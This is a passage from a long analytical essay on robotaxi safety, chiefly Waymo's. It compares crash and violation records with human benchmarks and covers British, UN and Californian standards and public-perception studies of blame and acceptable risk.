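Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it offers no evidence about the freeway driving that California banned in November. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives human benchmarks for freeways, which Waymo plans to use when it has enough freeway miles. The company deserves some credit for publishing them early, because that makes it harder to pick a flattering benchmark later.

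Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, people would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

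At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, but it has three confirmed cases of serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. If none were, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because drivers with the human rate would have no fatal crashes over that distance only about once in 400 tries. If all three were, the evidence of any improvement would be weak, because those drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The expected six may also be too high, because Waymo's cars probably spend more time on slow streets than human drivers do. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes.

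If robotaxis had half as many fatal crashes per mile as people, researchers would need roughly 900 million miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. That is more than three times Waymo's total so far. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need another three years to get there, or less if its fleet grows. By then the company would have replaced its software many times, so the result would be an average across old and new versions.

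### Violations that hit nothing

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, welcomed the IIHS study. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that these technologies should be judged by "consistent data collected over millions of miles", and not by one viral video. This is good advice for judging whether robotaxis will injure more people than human drivers do, but it doesn't address the complaint that the cars break the law.

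Zoox found 62 unnecessary lane crossings, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times, Austin's cameras recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses, and police in San Bruno saw one illegal U-turn. None of these 106 moves led to a reported collision, so none of them counts toward a crash rate. A clean crash record would not exempt a human driver from a ticket for illegally passing a school bus.

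Waymo's defenders could answer that traffic laws exist mainly to prevent crashes, so a fleet with very few crashes must be breaking them in mostly harmless ways. This is partly right. The low injury rate limits how much harm the violations can be doing on average, and a car that edges over a lane line at walking pace with nobody nearby may be endangering no one.

The argument from crash rates fails for violations that rarely cause harm but are terrible when they do. Suppose one in 5,000 illegal passes of a school bus hits a child. The 19 passes in Austin would then have had a 0.4% chance of hitting anyone. Even with ten times as many passes, Waymo's crash rate would very probably have looked the same. A regulator who waited for the crash figures to rise would therefore not act until a child had been hit. Other violations cause harm without a collision, such as when a stationary robotaxi delays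 a fire engine.

### Why nobody knows the violation rate

No company publishes its robotaxis' violations per mile, which would be the obvious figure to compare. Teoh told reporters that Waymos don't get distracted or drunk and that "to our knowledge, they don't speed", according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The qualifier "to our knowledge" is justified, because crash reports give a car's speed only when it crashes.

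The rate of traffic violations by human drivers is no better known, because police record only the violations they see and choose to ticket, a tiny fraction of the total. Robotaxis get a different kind of attention because passengers film them and bystanders post what they see.

The available counts could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose human drivers break a traffic law once every 20 miles and police ticket one violation in 2,000, which gives one ticket every 40,000 miles. Suppose robotaxis break a law once every 1,000 miles and someone films or reports one violation in 20, which gives one known violation every 20,000 miles. The robotaxis would appear twice as bad as people while breaking the law one-fiftieth as often. If few people were watching the robotaxis, the counts could instead make them look better than they are relative to human drivers.

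### What data would settle it

A fair comparison would count chances to commit a violation as well as violations. For school buses, that means comparing the share of stopped buses that human drivers pass with the share that robotaxis pass, and NHTSA has already asked Waymo for the robotaxi figure. The same approach would work for red lights, crosswalks and closed lanes, as long as researchers defined each violation the same way for people and robotaxis.

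Companies could supply much of the robotaxi data from their cars' own records, and a regulator could check a random sample of the video. NHTSA set a precedent when it ordered Cruise to report its known traffic violations every 90 days. But a company can report only the violations it notices, and software that fails to recognise a school bus's stop arm will not record driving past it.

Roadside cameras would avoid that problem and would also record human drivers. If people ran one red light in 1,000 and robotaxis ran one in 2,000, researchers would need to watch about 47,000 arrivals at a red light by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take less than two weeks with cameras at 20 junctions, if 200 robotaxis a day arrived at a red light at each one. Rarer situations, such as a school bus unloading, would take far longer to study and would probably need cameras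 on the buses.

Tests can cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, assessed Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. No company uses Autoware to run a commercial robotaxi fleet in the United States, so the result is weak evidence about Waymo or Tesla. But regulators could give the same tests to commercial robotaxis and ordinary licensed drivers, and retest the robotaxis after each major software update.

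## Which human driver should a robotaxi be measured against?

A test that robotaxis and licensed drivers can both take still needs a pass mark. Regulators, courts and companies can base that mark on at least five versions of the human driver, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same act. Suppose a school bus has stopped on an undivided American road with its red lights flashing. A robotaxi slows down, then drives past. The children waiting on the pavement stay where they are, and nobody is hurt.

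| Human driver used as the standard | Does driving past count as a failure? |
|---|---|
| Average driver, by crash rate | No, because there was no crash |
| Careful and competent driver (Britain) | Yes, though one failure need not keep the cars off the road |
| Competent and careful driver (United Nations) | Yes, though the manufacturer has some say in how to apply the standard |
| Reasonable driver (negligence law) | Yes, but nobody can claim damages without an injury |
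| Waymo's always attentive driver | Outside the test, because no other road user did anything surprising |

### The average driver

The simplest comparison is between crash rates. Engineers say a self-driving car has a "positive risk balance" if it is safer than a human-driven one, which usually means fewer deaths per mile, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). This comparison counts illegal driving only when it ends in a crash.

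The average is also a fairly low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers cover 95% of all miles and have 2 crashes per million miles, while impaired and distracted drivers cover the other 5% and have 20. The average is then 2.9. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would have 14% fewer crashes than the average driver and 25% more than a careful one.

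Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 82% below the human benchmark, so careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as average to beat it. There is no good crash rate for careful drivers alone, partly because the same person may be careful one day and distracted the next.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

British courts judge human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver, as the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. Driving below that standard is the offence of careless driving, even if nobody is hurt, and driving far below it may be dangerous driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses this standard. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall.

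The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and the commissions left the choice to the government. When the government proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% did not. Several wanted a more ambitious standard.

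The Department for Transport published its draft principles on 17 June 2026, in a consultation called *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft set the standard at "equivalent to" a careful and competent driver, although the Act allows a higher one. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that one would add to the international requirements and delay the cars. The principles have no legal force yet. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final version should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

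The first of the ten principles is that the vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks. Others cover anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and following instructions from the emergency services. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes would count against it under these principles, whatever its crash rate. Driving past a school bus fits slightly less neatly, because Britain has no law that makes drivers stop for one, but a driver who ignored such a law in Texas could hardly be called careful.

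One failure would not automatically keep a vehicle off British roads. The Act requires an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction but sets no threshold. The department also rejected a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Its reasons are sound for crashes, because British trials are too small to prove a crash rate and officials would have to decide before the figures were available.

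Conduct is easier to measure than crashes. If a vehicle handled 300 staged roadworks in a row without a mistake, examiners could be 95% confident that it failed at fewer than 1 in 100 roadworks of that kind. The draft sets no such threshold, so much will depend on who does the judging. *Automated vehicles* reports that the Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete standard for assessing automated lane-keeping, defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. That level is well above average, and examiners know how to recognise it.

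### The United Nations regulation

A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same words as the British Act, requiring as a "general concept" that safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The world's main car markets, including the United States, China and the European Union, backed the new rules in June 2026, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

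Despite that headline, the regulation is legally still a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the countries concerned on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will have some freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver is. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a company explains how it applies the idea. It can compare its system with a model driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or both, and officials should not presume either method is better. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation also relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, written safety case and monitoring of cars on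 the road.

This flexibility makes sense for rules that have to cover everything from shuttles to lorries, but a company could choose the human driver that its software can most easily beat. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for comparing a system with it. It was happier that the draft also requires systems to follow traffic rules, react properly to priority vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. A company whose cars kept illegally passing school buses would struggle to meet those requirements, whichever model driver it chose.

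These rules do not yet bind American robotaxis. The United States takes part in a parallel agreement, under which each country puts the rules through its own process and can decline them in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### The reasonable driver

In a negligence claim, the illegal pass would be strong evidence of carelessness. California courts presume negligence when a driver breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law exists to prevent. The reasonable driver is expected to behave much like Britain's careful and competent driver, but a civil court considers the question only after someone is hurt, whereas a British police officer can report careless driving on an empty road.

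### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it begins. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that nobody drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

To model how fast such a driver responds, Waymo's researchers used recordings of real drivers who were watching the road when another road user did something surprising. Some surprises are sudden and others develop gradually. The researchers measured the time from the start of the surprising event to its end, which they call the ramp-up time, and fitted a straight line to the drivers' responses:

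response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Suppose the intercept is 0.5 seconds and the slope is 0.6 (both figures are invented). If a child darts out from behind a van and the ramp-up time is 0.3 seconds, the model driver responds after 0.68 seconds. If a car drifts across a lane line over 2 seconds, the model driver responds after 1.7 seconds. Varying the response time in this way is more realistic than using a fixed reaction time, because a driver needs longer to realise that a drifting car is a threat.

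Waymo can make the test harder by lowering the intercept, which is roughly like choosing a driver with quicker reactions from the population. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. In the example, taking 0.2 seconds off the intercept would let a driver at 30 mph start braking 2.7 metres earlier.

The model then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever works best. A real driver has to pick one, so this also makes the model harder to beat.

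Waymo runs the comparison mostly in simulation, using sensor data recorded on a closed track. It sorts the scenarios by type of conflict, such as a vehicle cutting across the robotaxi's path. In each group, the software must have no more collisions, and no more events likely to cause serious injury, than the model driver. A crash with a child pedestrian counts as such an event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian.

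The model driver drives well enough to be a demanding benchmark. Waymo's researchers placed it in simulations of real fatal crashes, in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. Waymo reported in 2022 that its own software prevented 93% in the same crashes. An outside test would be more convincing, because Waymo built the model, the software and the simulation.

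The main limitation is that these tests cover only responses to other people's surprising moves. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus creates the danger itself. If a child stepped out, the test would start with the car already beside the bus, just as Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica collision seems to start with the car already doing 17 mph. The robotaxi could pass the test and still hit the child. Waymo has other methods for checking the rest of its cars' driving, and Kusano and colleagues describe this one as only part of the evidence.

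### Can fewer injuries make up for illegal driving?

A fleet can reduce total harm while becoming more dangerous to some people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die afterwards, including 40 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10.

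Waymo's figures show nothing like this, since its injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen even more than its total. But an average can hide a smaller shift, such as a greater risk to children getting off school buses.

The best reason to tolerate some bad driving by robotaxis with a good average safety record is that more people would get hurt without them. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and have about 3 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 15 for human drivers. If people drove all those miles instead, there would be about 12 more injury crashes a week. If they drove only the half of those miles that carry passengers, there would be about 5 more. Suspending the whole service to prevent a handful of illegal passes would therefore probably injure more people than it protected.

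Koopman and Widen reply with the example of a car that rolls through stop signs when its software finds the junction clear. Even if a study showed that this prevented enough rear-end collisions to make roads safer overall, they think people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because a company would have automated breaking the law. The company could also be liable for negligence if the car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect. In 2022, Tesla recalled driver-assistance software that it had programmed to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

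The company could fairly answer that if rolling stops prevented injuries, a ban would hurt people for the sake of a rule. Koopman and Widen accept that such limits might reduce net safety. They want engineers to treat safety as a set of constraints a car must satisfy, only one of which is low overall risk. They say much less about what to do when constraints conflict, for example if a car can make room for a fire engine only by driving into a bus lane full of cyclists.

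Consent also matters. A parent is unlikely to accept a greater risk to a child at a bus stop even if drivers elsewhere have fewer collisions at junctions.

But the trade-off between preventing injuries and preventing illegal passes is mostly avoidable. Waymo could keep its cars away from school bus routes for a few hours a day, or fix the software, and keep nearly all the safety benefit. A low injury rate is a strong argument for letting the service continue, but it does little to justify leaving a known fault in place. NHTSA likewise does not excuse a manufacturer from a recall for faulty brakes just because the model has a good overall crash record.

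Britain's Act also separates the two questions, because a vehicle has to be able to travel both safely and legally. The British draft principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk, which is weaker than the department's statement that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group. Waymo's collision tests are stricter in one respect, because the software can't make up for poor results with pedestrians by doing well with cars.

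### Would a person with this record keep a licence?

Critics often put the complaint this way, and California's points system allows a rough answer. Under *CA Veh Code Section 12810.5* (Public.Law), the lowest threshold for presuming a driver negligent is four points in 12 months. The DMV sends a warning letter at two points in a year.

On freeways alone, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or ramps 24 times between 11 April and 9 November 2026, and one tried to drive around a police traffic break. Crossing a line of safety cones and disobeying a traffic officer each carry one point, according to California DMV's *Vehicle Code Violations Used in Negligent Operator Counts*. The DMV also counts violations in other states, so the Phoenix incidents would go on a Californian driver's record too.

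If one person had done all this and been caught and convicted every time, they would have 25 points in seven months, more than six times the one-year limit. The seven entries on 18 May alone would have been enough to reach that limit. The total excludes the school buses and the San Bruno U-turn, which would make the record worse.

The driver could ask for a hearing, where the DMV must give "due consideration" to how far they drive. Waymo could point out that its fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year, about as much as 15,000 ordinary drivers.

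If the same 25 points were spread at random among 15,000 people, the chance that any of them would have two points, enough for a warning letter, would be about 2%. Waymo's fleet was smaller earlier in the year, but even with half as many drivers the chance would be only 4%. So a single driver with all 25 points would lose their licence, but probably none of the 15,000 would get even a warning letter.

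### One driver or 15,000?

Treating the fleet as one driver is unfair because nobody drives 208 million miles a year. An excellent driver might get one ticket in 30 years, or about one every 400,000 miles. At the fleet's mileage, that driver would collect more than 500 points a year and reach the four-point limit in about three days, so even a fleet that drove this well would fail the test.

California's rules for lorry drivers suggest that high mileage should not excuse everything, though. Some holders of heavy-vehicle licences have a higher limit of six points in a year, according to California DMV's *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)*. But a violation in a heavy vehicle counts for one and a half times the usual points, so four ordinary tickets still reach the limit. A lorry driver may cover several times a commuter's mileage but gets no automatic allowance for it. This is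 hard on lorry drivers, but someone who drives all day can endanger more people than someone who drives to the shops.

Treating the fleet as 15,000 people is also misleading, because people make mistakes largely independently of one another, while Waymo's cars share software. Suppose there are 10,000 lane closures and ten cars pass each one. If human drivers go wrong once in 10,000 passes, there will be about ten mistakes, almost certainly at ten different closures. If the software fails at only one closure but fails there every time, the error rate will be the same, but all ten cars will drive at the same road crew.

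Averaging the fleet's violations over 15,000 imaginary drivers hides this clustering. If one of those drivers went through a line of cones, that would be little reason to worry about the other 14,999, but when one Waymo does it, the rest of the fleet might make the same mistake.

Neither reading accounts for software updates, which can correct every car within days but don't always work, as with Waymo's June update for closed lanes. A person who drove through cones again after being warned would look reckless. But the fleet may meet more closures in a week than a person meets in years, so some repeat failures are likely even if the software is improving. It would help to know both the failure rate per closure and how many more cars enter the same closed lane after the first one does.

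The California DMV can act against a negligent human driver after a single crash that kills or seriously injures someone, even if the driver has no points. It can also restrict a licence instead of suspending it, for instance by limiting when or where the person may drive. Its November ban on Waymo's freeway driving was a similar restriction.

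## What do passengers and the public expect, and how do they judge mistakes?

Lawmakers and engineers can define careful driving, but people apply their own standards when they decide whether to ride in a robotaxi or hear that one has hit somebody. Psychologists have studied these standards since about 2017, mostly by asking people who had probably never ridden in a robotaxi about hypothetical cars and crashes.

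### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, and concluded that the public wants self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. They inferred that figure from how respondents rated risks, and no respondent gave it directly. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". About half rated the risks for human-driven cars, and the rest rated the same risks for self-driving cars.

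The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers. Acceptance fell by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase in risk, so they could calculate the risk that a given share of the group would accept. They then divided the accepted risk for human-driven cars by the accepted risk for self-driving cars.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar result. These are the risks that half of each group would accept, beside the actual death rates:

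| Road deaths per million people a year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 188 | 85 |
| Acceptable from human-driven cars | 2.1 | 10 |
| Acceptable from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The actual death rate was about 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents would accept from human-driven cars, so by their standards human driving would be unacceptable too. They presumably still travel by road, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to what people tolerate in practice. The ratio between the figures for the two kinds of car is more useful because both groups answered the same questions, so a general tendency to understate acceptable risk should largely cancel out.

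On average, respondents in China wanted self-driving cars to be 2.4 times as safe as human drivers for injuries and 4.7 times as safe for deaths. In South Korea, the averages were 4.0 and 5.5. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by that measure, which is above both countries' averages for injuries. No company has driven far enough to show that it meets the averages for deaths.

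### Most people think they drive better than average

A car that is slightly safer than the average driver is still less safe than someone who drives much better than average, as most people believe they do. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested whether this belief explains why people demand such a high level of safety from self-driving cars.

In one study, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Half also said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded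 more safety.

Most people can be safer than the average driver, because the worst drivers push up the average crash rate. The first study also didn't let respondents rate themselves as worse than average. A second survey, of 896 people, dealt with both problems by asking respondents to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them, although the median driver is safer than only 50%. But the survey's wording was confusing, because the instructions defined "50% safer" as halving the risk of death, while the answer scale was the percentage of drivers the car should be safer than.

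In the third study, the researchers tried to make about half of the 1,925 online participants more modest by telling them that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. These participants ranked their own driving 12 percentile points lower than the others did. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars hardly changed. Across the whole study, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

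Overconfidence does not seem to be the main reason for people's high demands, since reducing it did not lower them. It probably explains part of what people want from any driver, but not why they want more from software.

Liu, Wang and Vincent found some evidence that trust explains the difference. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi with exactly average safety, driven either by a person or by itself. The students found the risk of the self-driving taxi less acceptable, and their statistical analysis linked this to lower trust rather than to fear. In another of their studies, both lower trust and stronger negative feelings helped explain why people were less willing to ride.

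The students had been told that the two taxis were equally safe. Either they didn't believe it, or they cared about something other than average safety, such as how the car would handle a situation its designers hadn't foreseen. Both would be reasonable, because a company's safety figures may be wrong, and a good average does little to reassure a passenger whose car is behaving inexplicably.

### Who gets the blame after a crash

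In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) described fatal crashes involving cars with two drivers. One driver controlled the car and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the driver in control failed to avoid a pedestrian and the other failed to intervene, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

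The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two experiments, which used online workers. It was 2.6 points in the last experiment, where 2,000 Americans from a nationally representative panel read what looked like a newspaper article. So the effect may be very small among the general public.

In another of their comparisons, which matters more for robotaxis, participants gave a fully automated car an average blame score of 75.6 when it failed to avoid a pedestrian. The car's score fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it. A human supervisor seems to draw blame away from the software, as Rafaela Vasquez may have done for Uber after the Tempe crash. PAVE's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises another experiment, in which participants mainly blamed the human in a partly automated car, even though they recognised that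 the automation had made the crash harder for that person to avoid.

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to share the blame. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) used a design closer to that case in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. In two experiments with 198 and 317 participants, some people read about crashes caused by human drivers and others read about automated cars making the same mistakes. Overall, participants blamed the automated cars slightly more, but the second experiment's results were inconclusive for simple driving situations.

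These results can both be right. Awad and colleagues asked people to divide blame between two drivers in the same car, while Franklin and colleagues asked about one driver who had failed alone. An empty robotaxi is more like the car with a single driver. But when a remote assistant gives the car a wrong answer, as happened at a school bus in Austin in January 2026, a human and a machine have both failed, as in Awad and colleagues' experiments. People might then blame the assistant more than the software, but this is a guess, because the second driver in those experiments was in the car and could take control.

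Even when a machine drives alone, the evidence on blame is mixed. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,647 people, and cites earlier studies with conflicting results. Participants first read a vague account of a crash between two cars and gave a self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100, compared with 59.8 for a human taxi driver. After learning more, including whether the crash was foreseeable and whether the driver had tried to prevent it, they blamed the car and the human about equally.

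The difference between the companies was eight times as large as the one between the car and the driver. Participants gave the company behind the self-driving car 68.4 points and the human driver's taxi company 34.8. This makes sense, because a robotaxi company chooses the software that drives its cars, while a taxi company cannot control its driver's every move.

Stojilović and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2021, in which participants read about six incidents and blamed the automated car more than a human driver in five of them. They blamed the human driver more when the car passed a stopped bus and hit people crossing in front of it. The researchers suggested that people thought only a human would realise that a stopped bus means pedestrians are nearby. Austin's school district has since made it clear that it expects robotaxis to account for this too when a school bus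 stops.

Some people also blame the software itself, which creates a problem in court because software cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that ran the system.

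In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. The experiment did not involve cars, but a similar shift in a robotaxi case could reduce the damages paid to an injured pedestrian. Stojilović and colleagues also found that people put slightly more blame on the victim of a crash when the other car drove itself (26.3 points, compared with 20.9).

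### What national surveys show

AAA, the American motoring association, has asked people for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Shariff and colleagues report that 63% said they were too afraid in late 2017, and 73% in April 2018, a month after the Uber crash in Tempe. In AAA's early 2025 survey, 61% of drivers were afraid and 13% said they would trust the car. The 2025 figures predate Waymo's school bus and freeway recalls and much of its growth, so opinion may have moved in either direction since.

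In 2023, about 70% of more than 2,000 British adults told the Institution of Mechanical Engineers that they would be uncomfortable travelling at 70 mph in a car with no human control.

Worry about human drivers doesn't seem to make people much more favourable to AI driving. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Rafe and Das (2026) analysed a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans said people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. Greater worry about local driving was linked to slightly higher ratings of AI as a driver relative to humans. It was also linked to less enthusiasm for AI in general, which lowered those ratings, and the two effects almost cancelled out. A single survey cannot establish that the worry caused either effect.

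People who have ridden in robotaxis can judge them from experience, but comparing riders with everyone else is misleading because riders choose to ride. Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 residents trust robotaxis. If 200 of those 300 and 50 of the other 700 take a ride, 80% of riders will trust robotaxis, compared with 13% of non-riders. A company could advertise this difference as proof that riding builds trust, even if no ride had changed anyone's mind. A better study would offer free rides to a random half of a group and then survey the whole group.

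### Too timid for some passengers

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had recently used robotaxis in China and took 22 rides themselves. Many of the passengers' complaints were about caution. One said the car kept letting others go first and once stood still for more than 30 minutes. Another said drivers in Wuhan cut in so often that the robotaxi was always braking hard. A third was annoyed when a robotaxi drove about a kilometre further to make a legal U-turn, because an ordinary taxi would have turned illegally and saved the time. Police in San Bruno had stopped a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn.

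Passengers disagreed about how well the cars handled pedestrians. A woman who had taken 67 rides said a human driver can sense whether a pedestrian wants to cross, but the robotaxi can detect only that someone is there. Another woman, with at least 20 rides, said the cars always yielded to pedestrians. Both could be right, because a car that can't detect who wants to cross may stop for everyone. Stopping for everyone would frustrate passengers, but it would be much safer than how Waymo's cars behaved at Geoffrey Fowler's crosswalk in San Francisco.

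Other passengers liked the caution. One found it reassuring after riding with human drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights late at night. Another had been in loud arguments with taxi drivers at night and felt safer with no driver. A man who had taken more than 100 rides said his early worries about the car losing power or signal had faded, but riders whose worries had come true would probably have stopped long before taking that many.

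The interviews help identify what bothers passengers, but not how common each complaint is. All 18 passengers were between 19 and 29, and 16 had used Baidu's Apollo Go. Everyone had ridden within the past six months, which excludes anyone who had stopped using robotaxis before then. Low fares had also attracted many of them. One paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 in a taxi, and people may forgive a slow ride more easily at that price.

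In the United States, Waymo has deliberately made its cars more assertive, and complaints of pushy or illegal driving have become more prominent. One of the Chinese passengers expected the robotaxi to be conservative and was "really shocked" when it suddenly cut in front of another vehicle. People may find a sudden move more alarming from a car that is usually timid, because they don't expect it.

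Passengers and other road users also want different things. A passenger who praises a robotaxi's bold merge might be angry about the same move if they were driving the car behind.

In three experiments reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues had participants read about human drivers and automated cars that did or did not use discretion to avoid danger or keep traffic moving. An example of such discretion would be crossing a solid line to make way for an ambulance. Participants blamed the automated car more, and trusted it less, than a human who made the same illegal move. When the move was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

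This makes flexibility risky for a robotaxi company. The passenger who wanted the illegal U-turn might be pleased with it on most trips, but if the car hit someone while turning, people would probably judge the company more harshly than they would a taxi driver. Zhang and colleagues conclude that companies and regulators need formal procedures for such decisions.

### Why people judge robotaxis harshly

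Robotaxis make some mistakes that a sober human would very rarely make, such as driving into a clearly visible chain. Franklin and colleagues found that people blame any driver more for a mistake in an easy situation. Averaged across humans and machines, blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. If the public judges robotaxis the same way, 20 low-speed bumps into gates could damage a company's reputation more than one serious, unavoidable crash.

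It is partly reasonable to infer from an easy mistake that a robotaxi drives badly in general, since a human driver who fails at something easy may well fail at harder things. The inference is less reliable for software, which can fail to detect a chain and still react faster than any person to a child running into the road. But because the cars in a fleet share software, one robotaxi's mistake supports a broader conclusion than one person's does.

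Passengers' lack of control is another common explanation, but it cannot be the whole one. A passenger in Deng and He's study said she felt helpless because she could not intervene if something went wrong, and Elliot Slade had the same problem when his Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone. But taxi passengers don't control the car either, and Shariff and colleagues still found that people demanded more of a self-driving car than of a human ride-hailing driver.

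Robotaxi passengers have no driver they can ask to slow down or explain a sudden stop. During one of the researchers' own rides, the car drove abnormally slowly, and the frightened passenger could not find an emergency button. She found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver stopped the car, but nobody told her what had gone wrong. Several of the interviewed passengers wanted the car to explain sudden braking. Such explanations would be easy to provide and might increase trust more than another safety statistic would.

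Companies may also make people angrier by promising safety. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect its owner. Robotaxi companies promote their cars partly as protection from bad human drivers, so an injury can feel like a betrayal. Supporters of the technology have often promised that it would eliminate up to 94% of road deaths. That figure assumes that every death attributed to human error would disappear and that software would cause no new ones.

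Stewart and Gallegos (2025), in *What would I see in court?*, had 403 Americans read about four crashes and speeding offences in which a self-driving car with a human at the wheel misread a road sign. The researchers then asked how respondents' view of the manufacturer would change if it had advertised that drivers could stop watching the road. In three of the four cases, more than half said they would blame it more. This is only weak evidence about robotaxis, because the question strongly encourages that answer and a robotaxi passenger does not have to watch the road.

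Viral videos probably make the failures seem more common than they are. If one in 10,000 of Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California produced a mistake worth filming, there could be five new videos a day, and hardly anyone would post the uneventful rides. The rise in fear that AAA measured after the Tempe crash fits this explanation, although two surveys a few months apart can't prove that news coverage caused it. One of the Chinese passengers said she had trusted the cars on her first ride because she had heard nothing bad about them.

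But videos can't fully explain why people demand more of self-driving cars, because participants in the experiments did so even when the researchers told them exactly how safe the cars were. Some videos also show real faults, such as one of a Waymo driving around a school bus in Atlanta.

### Is it reasonable to demand near-perfection?

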